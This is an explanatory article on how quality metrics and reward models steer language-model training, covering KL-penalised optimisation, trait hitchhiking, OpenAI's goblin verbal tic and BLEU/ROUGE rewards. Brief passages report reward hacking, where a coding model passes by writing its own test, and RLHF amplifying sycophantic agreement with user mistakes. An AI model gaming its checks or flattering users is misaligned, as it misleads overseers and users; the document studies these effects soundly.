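# Quality Metrics for Model Outputs and How They Steer Training

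## Quality metrics and where they enter training

A quality metric for language models is a rule or model that assigns a number to a piece of output to indicate how good it is. Some metrics count the words an answer shares with one a person wrote. Others are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers people tend to prefer, or programs that run a piece of code against its tests. Researchers use these scores to evaluate finished models and also to train models. The model produces answers, the metric scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, takes up a growing share of the computing power used to develop leading models, so what the metrics reward matters more than it used to.

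### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

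For a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and generating an answer means drawing one from that distribution. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes summarisation this way, with the article as the fixed opening text and a probability for every summary that could follow. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the language model being trained.

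The running example is a short Reddit post from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise such posts. A twenty-year-old man has his first ever date the next day, with a woman he met at a festival a few days earlier. They are going to cycle for half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and wants to know what to bring and what to do there. The task is to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that conveys the post faithfully to someone who cannot see it, and many different summaries would meet that requirement.

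### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer trains the network to predict the next token in a large body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Given the beach post, a base model might as easily produce another Reddit user's reply as a summary.

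Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally exclude the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Stiennon and colleagues had a filtered set of 123,169 posts, each with a summary by its writer, and held back about 5 per cent for checking. After this stage, a model given a post writes something recognisable as a summary.

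In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers instead of copying supplied ones. A metric scores each answer, and an update to the network's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert stresses that fine-tuning adjusts the model one token at a time towards a particular text, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the response as a whole and also provides information about which responses to avoid. In the summarisation work, the policy received a score only after it had completed the summary.

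The way developers combine these stages has changed a good deal. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, on roughly 10,000 examples, then trained a preference model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million fine-tuning examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a small run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialists for different domains, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and merging more than ten of them by distillation, which trains a single student model to match the specialists' probabilities on text the student has written. The amount of computing also varies. For DeepSeek R1, the model that made reinforcement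 learning on checkable problems famous, Lambert puts that stage at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and he reports that the share has grown considerably since.

### What next-token training leaves out

When a model is trained to predict human answers, the loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token the human wrote. The loss does not depend on how the model spread the remaining probability among other tokens. Collecting better human answers would not change this, so the model may also need a quality score.

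Suppose the human summary of the beach post contains the word "cycling". One model gives "cycling" a probability of 0.6 and "biking" the other 0.4. Another model also gives "cycling" 0.6, but gives "driving" the other 0.4. Both incur a loss of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, even though the second model invents a fact in four summaries out of ten and the first never does. Maximum likelihood, the technical name for the objective of predicting human text, does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. Stiennon and colleagues list this among the reasons that predicting human text is different from producing good text.

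A perfect predictor would give "driving" almost no probability, since people who summarise such a post almost never write it. But real models have limited capacity and data, so they misplace some probability, and the loss does not favour harmless errors over harmful ones.

Stiennon and colleagues name two more causes. The first is that the objective rewards the model for matching every human example, including the poor ones. The man with the date wrote in his post that he was "a bit scared", but in his own summary he wrote that he is "terrified", and a model that trains on this pair learns to exaggerate a little. The second is that the model predicts the next token of a human text during fine-tuning, but continues its own text in use. One odd word puts it in a context unlike anything in its training data, where the next word is more likely to be odd as well. Searching for the text with the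 highest probability under the model does not reliably fix this, because the result can be repetitive.

Scoring the whole output avoids much of the trouble, because whether a summary omits the man's question or contradicts the post depends on the complete text. The model being trained wrote that text, so the score applies to that model's own mistakes, which may differ from those of human writers. The score can also penalize an invented fact as heavily as a reader would, if the underlying metric does.

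### Reward, distance and the trusted score

A metric's score is called a reward when it is used to train a model. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average score over prompts from the training set and answers sampled from the policy for those prompts.

Developers rarely maximise the reward alone. They keep a copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. To compute it, take an answer y that the current policy π has written for a prompt x, divide the probability that π gives it by the probability that the reference policy ρ gives it, take the natural logarithm, and average over many answers:

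KL(π, ρ) = average over y drawn from π of ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

The unit is the nat. If the policy has not changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If every answer it now writes is ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted this quantity from the reward answer by answer, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same:

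R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

Here r is the metric's score and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started, which leaves it less free to raise the score. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the metric was trained on, since the metric's scores are less reliable for other summaries.

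A metric can also improve output with no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest. With n = 16, the reader of the beach post gets the best of sixteen summaries, as the metric ranks them, from a model whose weights have not changed. The selected answers still follow a different distribution from the raw ones, and its distance from the original has a simple formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use:

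KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

That gives about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Because the distance grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of draws needed to go further rises quickly, and reaching about 10 nats takes 60,000 draws per prompt.

Gao and colleagues also supply two terms for describing a problem that all these methods share. The proxy score is what training or selection tries to raise, and the gold score is a more trusted measure that researchers hold back to check whether quality really rose. Ideally the gold score would come from people, but human labels cost too much for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues wanted. They instead used a preference model with 6 billion parameters, and trained smaller preference models on its labels to serve as proxies. "Gold" is therefore a relative term. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues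 defined a good summary by their own judgement, hired labellers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves, and then trained a model to predict the labellers' choices. The labellers' choices approximate the researchers' judgement, and the model's predictions approximate those choices, so each step can lose part of what the researchers meant by a good summary.

### Measuring a model and training one

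Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that people who build evaluation metrics and people who build reward models do much the same job, since both want a function that scores the quality of generated text. He found that the two groups seldom cite each other, with citations between the fields making up fewer than 10 per cent of the total, and that they use different names for the same methods. An evaluation metric often covers one defined property, such as whether an article supports its summary, while a reward model has to score responses to whatever a user might ask for, including requests that the language model should refuse.

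The more important difference is the effect of an error in the metric. If a metric overrates long summaries, a team using it to compare two finished summarisers may pick the wordier one when the other is better. This harms the people who trusted the metric, but it does not change the models, and anyone who spots the bias can score the stored outputs again with a better metric.

When the same metric supplies the reward, the policy draws several summaries of the beach post, the longest tends to score highest, and the update makes long summaries more likely. The next batch is longer on average, and its longest summaries again tend to score highest. The metric's bias toward length becomes part of the model's behavior, and rescoring the outputs will not remove it. Random errors matter less in either use because they tend to cancel over many outputs. Errors that correlate with some feature of the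 text, such as length or a confident tone, do the damage, because the policy can learn to produce more of that feature.

The score used to train a model is weak evidence of that model's quality, whether it comes from an automatic metric or from human labellers. Ziegler and colleagues bought their comparisons from the labelling company Scale AI, and they call it "perilous" to evaluate the resulting model with labellers from the same company, since a good result would show only that the training had fitted those labellers, quirks included. Gehrmann advises the two fields to share their methods but keep the training and evaluation roles separate, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

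### The main kinds of metric

Word-overlap metrics count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. Preference models, which many papers call reward models, are networks that learn to score outputs by training on people's choices between pairs. Answer checks compare an output with a known solution or run it against a set of tests, and their scores are called verifiable rewards. Rubrics list weighted criteria for a single prompt, and a judge, typically a prompted language model, decides which criteria the output meets.

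The kind of metric a developer can use depends largely on the task. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between preference models, which apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check. For the beach post, a program could enforce the limit of 48 tokens but little else. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and rubrics with a model as judge for the rest, where earlier practice would have called for a preference model. Even with an exact check, developers must decide what to reward and how much, since a mathematics answer may be right but rambling or needlessly long. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats this decision as one of the central difficulties of reinforcement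 learning.

Training a model this way raises three questions. What does the model learn to do under each kind of metric? How can many pairwise comparisons capture a judgement of quality that nobody has managed to write down as a formula, and what biases come with it? How does a poor metric waste the reinforcement-learning stage, and can the developer find that out before paying for the run?

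## How a score changes what the model writes

A score changes a model through many small adjustments to its weights. Each adjustment depends on how the model's answers to a prompt compare with one another, rather than on their absolute quality. This explains much of what a model learns in reinforcement learning, including unintended habits.

### One update

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post and a preference model scores them 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. Their average, 0.5, is the baseline. Subtracting it from each score gives that summary's advantage: 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7. The update makes summaries with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and it has a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

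For each summary yᵢ, the training software computes ∇ ln π(yᵢ | x), the direction in which to change the network's weights so that the log probability of that summary rises fastest. The weights, written θ, then move by

θ ← θ + α × average over i of Aᵢ ∇ ln π(yᵢ | x)

where Aᵢ is the advantage and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The policy writes new answers with the new weights and the cycle repeats, normally with many prompts in each step.

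The expected reward for a prompt is the sum over all answers of π(y | x) r(x, y), so its gradient is the sum of r(x, y) ∇π(y | x). Since ∇π = π ∇ ln π, that sum equals the average of r ∇ ln π over answers drawn from the policy, which can be estimated from a handful of samples. This doesn't require differentiating the metric, so the metric can be a program or a person. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the scores reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. If the four scores had been 101.2, 100.6, 100.4 and 99.8, an update without a baseline would have pushed hard towards all four summaries, including the worst, and the differences between them would have emerged only over a great many samples.

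In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) name three methods of this family that developers use: PPO, RLOO and GRPO. They differ partly in their baseline. PPO trains a second network to predict the score, RLOO averages the scores of the other answers to the same prompt, and GRPO averages the scores of the whole group. GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In the example the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO would use advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. If all four summaries had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

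The log probability of a summary is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and the simplest version of the method multiplies the whole sum by a single advantage. Suppose the best summary scored well because it mentioned the half-hour ride, and it also happened to begin with "So". The update makes both the mention and the opening word more likely. Such accidental effects cancel over many samples, as a metric's random errors do, unless "So" appears somewhat more often in the good summaries.

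### Where the updates lead

With the KL penalty in place, an answer's effective score, r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], drops as the answer becomes more probable. Here π_ref is the reference policy, the ρ of the earlier formula. The pushes balance once every answer to the prompt has the same effective score. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for π gives the policy at which training would come to rest:

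π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π\*(y | x) is the probability that the best policy assigns to answer y for prompt x, while r and β are still the metric's score and the weight of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

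Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs almost no machinery. For any policy q, substituting the formula for π\* and rearranging yields

expected reward under q − β KL(q, π_ref) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(q, π\*)

The left side is what training tries to maximise. On the right, only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the only maximum is at q = π\*. Dymetman traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made practical use of it in *Direct Preference Optimization* by inverting it, so that a policy's probabilities imply a reward.

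Take three possible summaries of the beach post and pretend they are the only ones. A vague summary (a man is nervous about a date) has reference probability 0.5, a partial one that also mentions the beach has 0.3, and a full one that adds the bicycle ride and the man's question has 0.2. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79, and dividing by that sum gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The full summary has gone from least likely to most likely. Other scores lead elsewhere:

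| Scores (vague, partial, full) | β | Vague | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 100, 101, 102 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the optimum, because the extra factor of exp(100/β) also appears in Z(x) and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any amount that is the same for all answers to a prompt, even if it differs between prompts. A metric can therefore score the summaries of one post far too high and those of another far too low without affecting the optimum, as long as the differences between scores for the same post are correct.

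Order and spacing do matter. Reversing the scores sends most of the probability to the vague summary. Raising the top score from 2 to 4 leaves the order as it was but lifts the full summary from 0.53 to 0.89. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another shows why:

π\*(a | x)/π\*(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x)/π_ref(b | x)] × exp([r(x, a) − r(x, b)]/β)

How much the odds between two summaries change depends only on the difference in their scores and on β, which sets how much each point matters. With β = 1, a lead of 0.69 points doubles the odds in favor of the higher-scoring summary. Doubling β has the same effect as halving all the scores, which is why the odds change so little in the last row of the table.

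Best-of-n selection, by contrast, uses only the ranking. With four draws from the reference policy, it picks the full summary if that summary appears at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. This probability is the same whether the full summary scores 2 or 4.

Because the weights are exponential, extreme scores have a large effect. With β = 1, a summary that the reference policy writes once in a million draws must score about 13.8 points above all others to reach a probability of one half, but with β = 0.05, a lead of 0.7 points is enough. A metric can therefore score nearly all answers correctly and still have a bad optimum if it greatly overrates a few rare ones. A real training run is partly protected by chance, because the policy learns about an answer only by writing it and may never write the overrated ones.

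Real training also departs from the formula when two answers have the same score. At π\*, the odds between them stay as they were before training, but a single update without the penalty can change those odds. If each answer had its own logit (a parameter for its log probability before normalisation), the update would change that logit in proportion to π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − average reward]. For two answers with the same above-average score, the logit of one with probability 0.4 would rise four times as much as that of one with probability 0.1, because the policy writes it more often.

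Whether training penalises drift from the starting model matters when a reward gives full marks to two kinds of solution. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how habits learned in fine-tuning carry over between contexts, includes a coding experiment in which the model earns the maximum reward if its program passes the real tests, or if a test function that the model wrote itself runs without an error. With the penalty, the optimum keeps the original odds between honest and dishonest solutions, while plain updates favour whichever kind the model already produces more often.

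### Everything that goes with a high score

A developer usually wants to know what will happen to some property of the text. Let f(y) be any number one can read off an answer: its length, say, or 1 if it contains a particular word and 0 if not. For a fixed prompt, consider the policies

π_η(y) = π_ref(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z(η)

At η = 0 this is the reference policy, and at η = 1/β it is the optimum. Raising η corresponds to weakening the penalty. To see how the average of f changes along the way, take the logarithm of π_η and differentiate. The derivative of ln Z(η) is the average reward under π_η, so

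d ln π_η(y)/dη = r(y) − E_η[r]

where E_η means the average over answers from π_η. An answer gains probability when its score is above the current average and loses it when below. Multiply by π_η(y) to get the change in the probability itself, then by f(y), and sum over all answers:

d E_η[f]/dη = E_η[f r] − E_η[f] E_η[r] = Cov_η(f, r)

The average of any feature of the model's answers changes at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the reward. This covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to score higher, whether or not the feature caused the higher score. Training on a metric that responds only to completeness will therefore lengthen summaries if complete summaries tend to be longer. The reward's covariance with itself is its variance, so the average reward rises fastest when the model's answers differ most in score.

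In the three-summary example, the partial and full summaries mention the beach. They make up half of the reference policy's output, the covariance between mentioning the beach and the scores 0, 1 and 2 is 0.35, and at β = 1 their share reaches 0.82. Now suppose that the vague and full summaries both end in an exclamation mark. This feature starts at a share of 0.70, and its covariance with the reward is −0.09, so its share first falls, to 0.68 at η = 0.5. As η increases further, the full summary gains enough probability to reverse the decline, and the share rises to 0.71 at η = 1 and 0.84 at η = 2. A covariance measured before training gives the initial direction of a feature's change, which can later reverse.

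*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for the total change in a feature f between the reference policy and the optimum. The change is the covariance of f with exp(r/β) under the reference policy, divided by Z. The exponential gives very high rewards extra weight, so a few rare answers with such rewards can reverse the direction of the change once optimisation is strong enough.

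For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance simplifies to p(1 − p) times a gap, where p is the share of answers that have the feature and the gap is their average score minus the average score of the rest. A feature that the policy never produces cannot become more common, however well it would have scored, but a rare one can. If a mannerism appears in one answer in a thousand and always adds 3β to the score, with everything else equal, its odds are about twenty times higher at the optimum, and it appears in about one answer in fifty.

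These are averages within a prompt. If answers about mythology score higher than answers about tax and also contain more goblins, that alone doesn't make "goblin" more common, because differences between prompts cancel. The word becomes more common only if, among answers to the same question, those that contain it score higher. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) adds that when the rewarded behaviours occur independently of one another, the reward splits into separate terms inside the exponent, one for each behaviour, so they don't affect each other. A feature that is independent of everything the metric rewards has no covariance with the score, so its frequency doesn't change. Features of real text are rarely this independent.

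Biologists have known this result for decades. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) credits George Price, who in 1970 described selection as a covariance between a trait and fitness, and Robertson, who found the formula independently in 1966 while working on dairy farming. For a language model, the answers correspond to organisms and exp(ηr) corresponds to the number of offspring. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive Price's equation for reinforcement learning and use "trait hitchhiking" to mean the rise or fall of traits that the reward does not target.

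The derivation assumes that the policy moves along the family π_η, but real training follows that path only roughly, because it takes noisy steps from a few samples, stops early, and adjusts weights that affect every answer at once. Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by comparing its estimates with the changes they measured in language models trained with GRPO, and the two matched closely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related forecast, which combines how common a behaviour is after supervised fine-tuning with how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. The forecast predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using measurements taken before reinforcement learning began.

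Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect for one feature, agreement with a user's mistake. They sorted prompts by whether preference models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed or to answers that corrected the mistake, then applied best-of-n selection. As n increased, agreement became more common on prompts where it scored higher and less common on prompts where correction scored higher. The test didn't change the model's weights, so it supports the selection argument but provides little evidence about training.

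### The goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the best-known case in a commercial product, in which OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check on the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

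The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", which is nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Some of the excess presumably came from the instruction, since a request for playful language will bring out some whimsy without any special training, and OpenAI also treats the instruction as a partial explanation.

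The stronger evidence comes from the training runs. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward that stood out was designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It gave the outputs with these words higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. This difference in scores is the gap from the covariance formula, and OpenAI correctly measured it among answers to the same problem. Nobody had decided to reward goblins, but the reward favoured a playful style and playful answers sometimes contained creatures, so creatures went with high scores.

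The audit fits the prediction about direction, but we can't use it to test the prediction about speed because OpenAI didn't publish the size of the gap or how frequent the words were at the start of training. The gap was not positive in nearly a quarter of the datasets.

The covariance result also doesn't explain why creature words spread beyond the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when that instruction was present, yet as creature words became more common with it, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The derivation treats each prompt separately, and if a model had separate parameters for every prompt, the reward would have increased creature words only under the Nerdy instruction. There are two possible explanations for the spread.

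A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy instruction can make it more likely everywhere. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines this sharing in small experiments on arithmetic, where some wrong strings also earned reward. Correct answers had almost nothing in common across prompts, unlike a string that earned reward on every prompt. Sharing across prompts could either suppress or amplify such a shortcut. By analogy, a stock word that fits into any metaphor should spread more easily than a good answer to a particular question.

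The other possible explanation is reused data. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces the tic more often, and those outputs enter the supervised fine-tuning data, which strengthens the tic further. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Because the model learns to imitate this data, the tic can persist without the reward.

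OpenAI does not say how much each route contributed, and it reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward. It concludes only that the evidence, taken together, "suggests" transfer from the personality training. *PoEM* (2026), which uses existing models to predict the results of reinforcement learning, gives another reason for caution: training may move a model in some directions regardless of its reward. The case also does not settle where other verbal tics come from. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, review the research on words that models overuse, such as "delve", and find that preference training plausibly contributes, though exactly how remains unclear.

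To fix the problem, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that had favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained the creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when the personality was retired, but they would have dropped even if the model's weights had not changed, because most of them came from conversations with users who had chosen Nerdy.

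GPT-5.5 is a more informative case because it never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses left out. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that the model never talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

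## Scoring text by word overlap with a reference

Word-overlap metrics are the simplest quality metrics. Translation and summarisation researchers developed them to compare finished systems, and some translation researchers also tuned their systems to raise the scores. From about 2015, researchers used the metrics as rewards for training neural networks by reinforcement learning, but human readers often did not like the results.

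### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), introduced in 2002, scores machine translations using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Single-word matches mostly indicate that the output has the right content, and longer matches mostly indicate that it is fluent.

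Under a naive count, the output "drug drug drug drug" would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "drug". BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the number of times it occurs in the reference, so p₁ falls to 1/4 if "drug" occurs there once. With several references, the limit is the n-gram's highest count in any one of them.

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system could write only the few words it was sure of. A brevity penalty, BP, counters this:

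BLEU = BP × exp[ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) / 4 ]

BP is 1 if the output's length c exceeds the reference's length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. The exponential of the averaged logarithms is a geometric mean, so a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero. This would often happen if sentences were scored individually, but the original BLEU sums the n-gram counts over the whole test set before dividing, giving one score per translation system.

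ROUGE, a metric for summaries, followed in 2004. ROUGE-N is based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. Recall makes sense when every system must write to the same length, as in early summarisation contests with a 100-word limit, because no system can raise its score by writing more. When lengths vary, researchers usually report the F-score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). ROUGE-L instead uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

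Take the reference "The drug did not reduce deaths", which has six words, and the false summary "The drug did reduce deaths", which has five. All five words of the summary occur in the reference, so precision is 5/5. Recall is 5/6, and F is 0.91. The summary "Deaths were no lower with the medicine" is faithful, but of its seven words only "deaths" and "the" occur in the reference. Its precision is 2/7, its recall 2/6 and its F 0.31. Other versions of the metrics also fail to put the faithful sentence ahead:

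| Metric | "The drug did reduce deaths" (false) | "Deaths were no lower with the medicine" (faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, F | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-2, F | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, F | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| BLEU, n up to 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| BLEU, n up to 4 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas count "not" as one of six words, with no more weight than "the". If ROUGE-1 were the reward and β were 0.1, the gap of 0.60 would multiply the odds of the false sentence against the faithful one by about 400 at the optimum. The last row has two zeros because neither sentence shares a run of four words with the reference, which makes the geometric mean zero. Researchers therefore have to add a small smoothing term when they apply BLEU to single outputs.

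The metrics were still useful for their original purpose of comparing systems. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports that ROUGE ranks summarisation systems reliably when researchers average its scores over many documents, but can hardly tell good summaries of the same document from mediocre or bad ones. Both can be true because averaging reduces noise. Suppose one system's summaries deserve 1 point more than another's on average, and accidents of wording add to every score independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a single article, the better system scores higher about 53 per cent of the time. Averaged over 10,000 articles, the noise in the difference shrinks to 0.14 points, and the better system practically always scores higher.

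Training depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, which ROUGE does poorly. Its errors also do not all cancel out as random errors would. An article's reference stays the same throughout training, so the updates repeatedly push the policy towards that writer's wording. They also reinforce, on every prompt, any habit that generally raises overlap, such as copying stock phrases from the article.

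### Training on the test metric

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gave two reasons for training on BLEU and ROUGE anyway. First, errors build up when a model continues its own text. Second, researchers trained models to predict one word at a time but judged them by an overlap score for the whole text, so it seemed sensible to optimise that score directly. Overlap counts have no usable gradient, but reinforcement learning can optimise them without one.

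Reinforcement learning was difficult because there are so many possible texts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word headlines, and a model that starts from random weights almost never writes one worth reinforcing. Ranzato and colleagues, at Facebook's AI laboratory, could not get reinforcement learning to work from such a start. Their method, MIXER, first trains the model to imitate reference texts. It then applies reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each text, while the model still imitates the reference for the rest, and extends the reinforced part backwards in stages until it covers the whole text. Later post-training also put imitation before reinforcement.

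"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" tested MIXER on three tasks, training each model on the same metric used to test it. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22 (on a scale of 0 to 100) for headlines written from the first sentence of a news article. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 for translating German subtitles of TED and TEDx talks into English, and from 27.8 to 29.16 for image captions.

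Ranzato and colleagues also scored the headline models on the metric they had not been trained on. The model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model with no reinforcement learning. The model trained on BLEU improved on both metrics, scoring 9.32 on BLEU and 15.1 on ROUGE. They concluded that models should be trained on the metric used at test time. But training on ROUGE raised the ROUGE score by a quarter and lowered the BLEU score by more than a quarter, so at least one of the two metrics had stopped measuring quality. A possible cause is that their ROUGE-2 measured only recall, which does not penalise extra words, and that headlines could run to 15 words when the average in the data was about 10. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

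One of their sample headlines shows a different weakness. The article began with the prime minister's warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures, and the reference headline was "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action". MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which turns a condition into a statement of fact. It shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference, so it scores zero on ROUGE-2. A faithful headline such as "Athens must act fast or go broke" would also score zero, so training on ROUGE-2 could not have steered the model from the false headline to the faithful one.

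Others soon built on MIXER. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists an actor-critic method and SeqGAN. In the actor-critic method, a second network estimates the final score from a partly written text. SeqGAN introduced adversarial training, in which the reward comes from a network that learns to tell machine text from human text. In summarisation the overlap score remained standard, and in 2019 Böhm and colleagues called ROUGE the most widely used reward for training summarisers by reinforcement learning.

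### What human readers thought

In Google's 2016 neural translation system, reinforcement learning raised BLEU scores but did not improve human ratings of the translations.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2017 comparison by Paulus and colleagues of three models that summarised news articles. The first learned only to imitate reference summaries. The second was trained only on a ROUGE-L reward, with the score of the model's own most likely summary as the baseline. The third combined the two objectives, with a weight of 0.9984 on the reward and 0.0016 on imitation. People rated the ROUGE-only model less readable than the imitation-only model, and they rated the combined model highest for both readability and relevance.

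The weights make imitation's share look smaller than it was, because the reinforcement term is also multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often a small fraction. Even so, a modest amount of imitation was enough to make a harmful reward useful. It probably worked much as the KL penalty does now. ROUGE gives a clumsy sentence the same score as a well-formed one with the same overlap, while imitation makes clumsy wording less likely at every token.

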